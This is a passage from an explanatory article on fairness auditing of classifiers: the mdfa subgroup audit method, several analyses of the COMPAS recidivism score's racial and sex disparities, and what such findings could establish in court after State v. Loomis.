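Němeček and colleagues then used the solver to train classifiers that meet a limit on subgroup violations. The solver finds a classifier, searches for a group for which it exceeds the limit, adds a constraint for that group and repeats the process. This took at most 47 constraints, whereas writing one for each of the 56 million groups would be impractical. On people outside the training data, violations were slightly above the limit, mostly by less than half, and accuracy fell modestly.

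### What exact search could offer mdfa

Němeček and colleagues chose difference measures partly because a solver can express them as sums over people. In the court example, the tool flags 20% of all defendants, so each flagged member adds 0.8 to a group's total and each unflagged member subtracts 0.2. The 200 people with S in G have a total of 60 × 0.8 − 140 × 0.2 = 20, and dividing by 4,000 gives their weighted gap of 0.005.

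Adding a person to a group can change the numerator or the denominator of its treatment ratio, and the effect depends on who else is in the group. The solver therefore cannot maximise the ratio directly with a linear formula.

Gamma is a sum. On balanced data, each flagged person with S adds a half to it, and each flagged person without S subtracts a half. Once the auditor has fixed the balancing weights, a solver could check whether mdfa's learner has found the largest gamma.

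A solver could also find the worst ratio by testing one threshold at a time. Let P be the number of flagged people with S in a balanced group, and Q the number of flagged people without S. The ratio is above r exactly when P − rQ is positive, which is a linear condition for any fixed r. The auditor can add alpha as a constraint and also require the group to contain equal weighted numbers of people with and without S.

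This would avoid the problem in the earlier example with three rules, where mdfa's penalty made it miss the correct group. Alpha excludes the driving offenders because they have only 60 flags, fewer than the required 80. At r = 2.75, defendants with no previous convictions score 66 − 2.75 × 22 = 5.5, so some permitted group has a ratio above 2.75. At r = 3.25, every permitted group has a negative score. Testing more values between these two would lead the auditor to the correct ratio of 3. Němeček and colleagues did not try this, and each test could take as long as a full search for a difference measure.

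Like GerryFair, mdfa relies on an approximate search and can miss groups, and nobody yet knows how far its results fall short of the true worst ratios. The ratio of 1.04 for German credit after the training repair may mean that the classifier treats small groups almost equally, or that mdfa missed a group that the classifier treats badly.

### Replication and later use

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the mdfa results, and the code does not seem to be public. The Adult, German credit and Crimes data sets are freely available, but anyone repeating the test would have to guess the audited features and the value of alpha.

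Vasquez and colleagues cite mdfa in their 2022 paper but do not run it. Their method, FORESEE, checks for risk before anyone trains a classifier. It uses decision trees to estimate how much the true outcome differs between people with and without S who have similar features.

In Adult, the fifth of people with the highest risk scores tended to be older, work long hours and be married or divorced. They resemble mdfa's worst group, which suggests that FORESEE and mdfa may be detecting the same pattern in the data. This is weak support for mdfa, however, because Gitiaux and Rangwala worked on both papers and used the same data set. FORESEE also measures differences in people's actual incomes, so it cannot confirm how much a classifier's predictions differ between similar men and women.

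## Audits of the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. The software combines a defendant's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire and produces scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including general and violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

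ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the records that many later audits have used. The news organisation obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a sample of 400 matches. They could follow 7,214 defendants for at least two years.

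Among defendants with no new arrest in that time, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias. In its favour, defendants with a medium or high score reoffended at similar rates in both groups, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

ProPublica also compared similar defendants, using a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal record, current charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely for violent reoffending. There was already evidence of unequal scores among similar people when Gitiaux and Rangwala ran mdfa on these records three years later, but mdfa could add a search for the defendants who fared worst.

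### What mdfa found

Gitiaux and Rangwala used about 7,000 of the Broward County defendants and counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. They compared black defendants with everyone else. Their abstract refers to violent reoffending, but they do not specify in the case study which COMPAS score they used. The table gives their averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| | All black defendants | All others | Black defendants in worst group | Others in worst group |
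|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 14% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Prior felonies | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Their main finding is that black defendants with little criminal history are three times as likely as similar defendants of other races to get a high-risk score. But the ratio for all defendants is about 2.8, so the disparity in the worst group is hardly larger than in the whole population. Rounding alone could account for the difference. The group's reported rates of 6% and 2% could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5% and from 1.5% to 2.5%, so its ratio could be anywhere between 2.2 and 4.3.

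mdfa therefore did not uncover a small group with an extreme disparity. What it found is that the disparity persists when the comparison is limited to people with short records. This is still informative, because black defendants had almost twice as many prior felonies on average, and longer records might have explained the gap between 14% and 5%.

In percentage points, the gap is smaller in the worst group (four) than in the population (nine). The black defendants' rate averages 6% across the splits, with a standard deviation of four points. Gitiaux and Rangwala do not report how many people the group contained.

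The paper describes the features as more narrowly distributed in this group than in the population, apparently because the standard deviations are smaller. However, the two sets of figures measure different things. If 6% of people have a high score, the standard deviation between individuals is about 0.24, but the table gives 0.04. That figure must be the spread of the group's average between splits, which does not measure how similar the people in the group are.

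### The certificates for race and sex

The March 2019 version of the paper also reports gamma, the size-weighted measure of a violation, from a single round of the search. The published version, *mdfa*, omits these results. Gamma was 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.004, when race was the sensitive attribute and the audited features were age, prior felonies, the degree of the current charge, and juvenile felonies and misdemeanours. Dropping the juvenile record made almost no difference. When the audit used only prior felonies and the degree of the current charge, gamma was 0.027, but its standard deviation rose to 0.019, so that result is weak evidence on its own.

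A gamma of 0.024 is surprisingly large. Even if the balanced group contained everybody, the gap between the two rates would have to be four times gamma, or about 9.5 percentage points. That is roughly the gap before balancing, but matching on criminal record should have narrowed the gap if people with longer records get higher scores. Perhaps the balancing had little effect, or the two sets of results come from different COMPAS scores. Either way, the certificate must cover a large part of the population. The worst group has a four-point gap, so its gamma could not be above 0.01.

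With sex as the sensitive attribute, gamma was −0.0001, with a standard deviation of 0.0006. Gitiaux and Rangwala conclude that there is no evidence of unequal treatment. But the small standard deviation suggests that the search selected almost nobody. A test set of 2,100 people would include about 200 with high scores. If the search had selected all of them, chance alone would have made gamma vary by about 0.003 between splits. A standard deviation of 0.0006 would fit a group of fewer than ten people.

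This looks more like a failure of the search than evidence of equal treatment, especially since other analyses of the same records found differences by sex. In ProPublica's regressions, women were 19% more likely than similar men to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, while their odds of getting one for violent reoffending were about half those of men. These regressions used a lower cut-off and controlled for later reoffending, so they do not directly contradict mdfa's result, but they make it unwise to conclude that COMPAS treats men and women alike.

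### Could age explain the disparity?

The finding on race may reflect some other difference between the black defendants in the group and the others that the audit missed. Criminal record is an unlikely explanation, because the difference of 0.12 prior felonies is small, and in ProPublica's regressions one extra prior offence raised the odds of a medium or high score by only 15% to 31%.

Age is a more serious candidate, but the table describing the worst group omits it. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. It also shows that a rule based only on age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, would wrongly flag black defendants more often than white defendants, by about ten percentage points.

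Rudin and colleagues also tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score behind each 1-to-10 score is a weighted sum in which each year of age has the same effect. They looked at defendants with no earlier record, who should have the lowest raw scores for their age. If the documentation were right, these lowest scores would fall in a straight line with age, but they followed a curve. The raw score for violent reoffending fell by about 0.2 points a year up to the age of 22, by 0.07 a year from then until the mid-thirties, and more slowly after that.

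Rudin and colleagues argue that this undermines ProPublica's regression, which they say assumed that age had a linear effect. The published regression instead used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The underlying worry still applies, because the middle band groups 26-year-olds with 44-year-olds. If black defendants were younger within each band, an effect of age could appear as an effect of race.

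Age probably explains part of the disparity in the worst group, but is unlikely to explain all of it. In the version of the records published by Boxer and colleagues, about 25% of black defendants and 18% of others were under 25. If COMPAS gave high scores only to people under 25, and to the same share of them regardless of race, black defendants would get high scores about 1.4 times as often as others, well short of 3 times. Age could matter more than this rough estimate, because the age mix may be different among people with short records, and teenagers score higher than people of 24.

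### The inputs that outsiders cannot see

COMPAS draws on 137 items, and most of them are missing from the public records. Rudin and colleagues had data on all four items in the part of the score that covers criminal involvement, eight of the nine about past violence, and three of the five about failures to comply with probation or other orders. They had none of the 12 items about work and education and none of the ten about substance abuse. One missing item is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage.

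An omitted input like this can make a tool appear to respond to race when it is responding to something else that differs by race, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. For one yes-or-no input to explain a threefold disparity by itself, it would have to be at least three times as common among the black defendants in the group as among the others. For example, if COMPAS gave high scores to one in eight people who have trouble finding work and to nobody else, rates of 6% and 2% would require 48% of the black defendants and 16% of the others to have trouble finding work. That is a large difference, but COMPAS adds up many inputs, and several smaller differences could have the same effect.

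Rudin and colleagues suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from each raw score, then trained several models to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Including race barely improved the predictions. For the violence score, it reduced the typical error of their best model from 0.450 to 0.439.

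However, a small improvement in prediction can reflect a sizeable difference in scores. About half of the defendants were black, so an improvement from 0.450 to 0.439 is roughly what one would expect if black defendants scored 0.2 points higher than others with the same age and record. For someone in their late twenties, being three years younger would raise the score by the same amount.

The effect on high scores could be even larger, because few people get them. Suppose the raw scores of similar people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.44, and 2% of those who are not black exceed the cut-off for high risk. Adding 0.2 points to their scores would put about 5.5% above it. A weak average dependence on race could therefore produce a nearly threefold disparity in high-risk scores, so both Rudin and colleagues and Gitiaux and Rangwala could be right.

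Neither analysis shows where the 0.2 points would come from. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could verify their hypotheses. They also found people with long records of serious violence who had the lowest possible violence score, and they attribute these scores to errors in the inputs or the calculation. Their main conclusion is that courts should use transparent models, which they say predict just as well.

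### Which inputs may justify a difference

Gitiaux and Rangwala answer the charge of omitted-variable bias by arguing that an auditor may deliberately leave out something the classifier uses, like the lender's postcodes. On this view, if COMPAS gives black defendants higher scores because more of them struggle to find well-paid work, matching defendants on their answers about work would hide the disparity. The opposite mistake to omitted-variable bias, controlling for something that should not have affected the decision, is called included-variable bias.

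The reply is convincing for the question about wages. Many people would say that a defendant's job prospects should not keep them in jail before trial, and an auditor who agrees can reasonably ignore those prospects when comparing defendants. It is less convincing for breaches of probation, which a judge might want to consider. It also depends on the auditor having chosen what to leave out. Gitiaux and Rangwala could not have included the answers about work or drug use, because the public records do not contain them. They cannot say how much of the disparity would remain if they matched defendants on every input they consider legitimate.

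Matching defendants on criminal record can understate the racial disparity. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, a black defendant with one prior arrest may have done less than a white defendant with one. Boxer and colleagues note that new arrests are a flawed measure of behaviour for the same reason, so records of reoffending cannot show which inputs are justified.

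### The bias scan on the same records

Reoffending data can still show whether the higher scores correspond to more arrests. The conditional bias scan can test this by searching for the strongest statistical evidence of unequal treatment. Boxer and colleagues ran it on 6,172 Broward County defendants, counting scores of 5 or more as high risk.

Among people who did not reoffend, the scan selected black men. COMPAS wrongly flagged 44% of them and 19% of other men, a statistically significant result. For black defendants of both sexes, the figures were 42% and 20%. As with mdfa, the selected group was only slightly worse off than black defendants in general. The groups selected by the two methods are otherwise quite different, because the scan did not narrow the comparison to people with short records. This is partly because its scoring favours large groups and its cut-off is lower.

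When Boxer and colleagues instead compared people with the same COMPAS result, they found no significant bias against black defendants. The group that scored highest was flagged black defendants aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences. Of these, 50% reoffended, compared with 52% of similar flagged defendants of other races. This supports Northpointe's case that a given score means the same thing regardless of race, and suggests that inputs missing from the public records may help predict future arrests.

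The scan does not clear COMPAS of the disparity that mdfa found, because it used a different cut-off and mostly different people. Gitiaux and Rangwala could have checked whether the black defendants with high scores in their worst group reoffended as often as the others, but they do not report this. With so few high scores in the group, the answer might have been inconclusive.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the files on reoffending within two years. The error could affect any comparison that depends on who reoffended. mdfa does not use data on reoffending, so the error would affect its results only if it changed which defendants were in the file.

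### State v. Loomis

Gitiaux and Rangwala cite the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on what a defendant has to prove. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned this when refusing probation and imposed consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

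Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process because he could not check a secret formula, the score described groups rather than him, and it took sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also receive written warnings, including one that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.

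The Wisconsin Supreme Court required Loomis to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge had relied on an improper factor. He failed, partly because the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Gitiaux and Rangwala misread the case as requiring proof about the algorithm.

An audit of COMPAS would not meet that burden by itself, however strong its statistics, because it contains no evidence about the judge. The court also accepted the use of sex in the score, on the ground that it improved accuracy. It did not have to consider whether this violated the constitutional right to equal protection, because Loomis had not raised the point. He also made no claim about race, which American courts generally treat more strictly than sex.

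### What a finding could establish in court

A claim of disparate treatment requires proof of intent, but mdfa measures only an association. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a study showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences did not prove that anyone had intentionally discriminated in the defendant's case.

The documented formula for COMPAS also has no term for race. If that is accurate, any racial disparity must come from other inputs. Gitiaux and Rangwala would still call the disparity disparate treatment in their statistical sense, but a lawyer would probably call it disparate impact. Disparate-impact claims are the weaker kind in late 2026 because the federal government has retreated from enforcement. The statutes that still allow private disparate-impact claims mostly cover areas such as employment and housing, so they are of little use to someone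 contesting a sentence.

A court that accepted the disparity as unjustified would still have to decide whether it affected a particular defendant. In the worst group, 6% of black defendants have a high score, compared with 2% of others. If equal treatment would have lowered the black defendants' rate to 2%, there is about a two-thirds chance that a black defendant in this group with a high score has it because of the disparity. That might meet a "more likely than not" standard, but it probably would not amount to clear and convincing evidence. The calculation also assumes that both rates are accurate and that no omitted input explains the gap.

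A defence lawyer could more realistically use the finding to argue about how much weight a score deserves. The Wisconsin Supreme Court intended its written warnings to help judges decide this, and the lawyer could point out that the general warning about race applies to people with short records like the client's. The lawyer could also ask the court to order disclosure of the missing inputs. Loomis could check his own answers to 21 questions, but one person's answers can't show whether the inputs explain a difference between groups, and defendants don't have the data Northpointe could use to test this.
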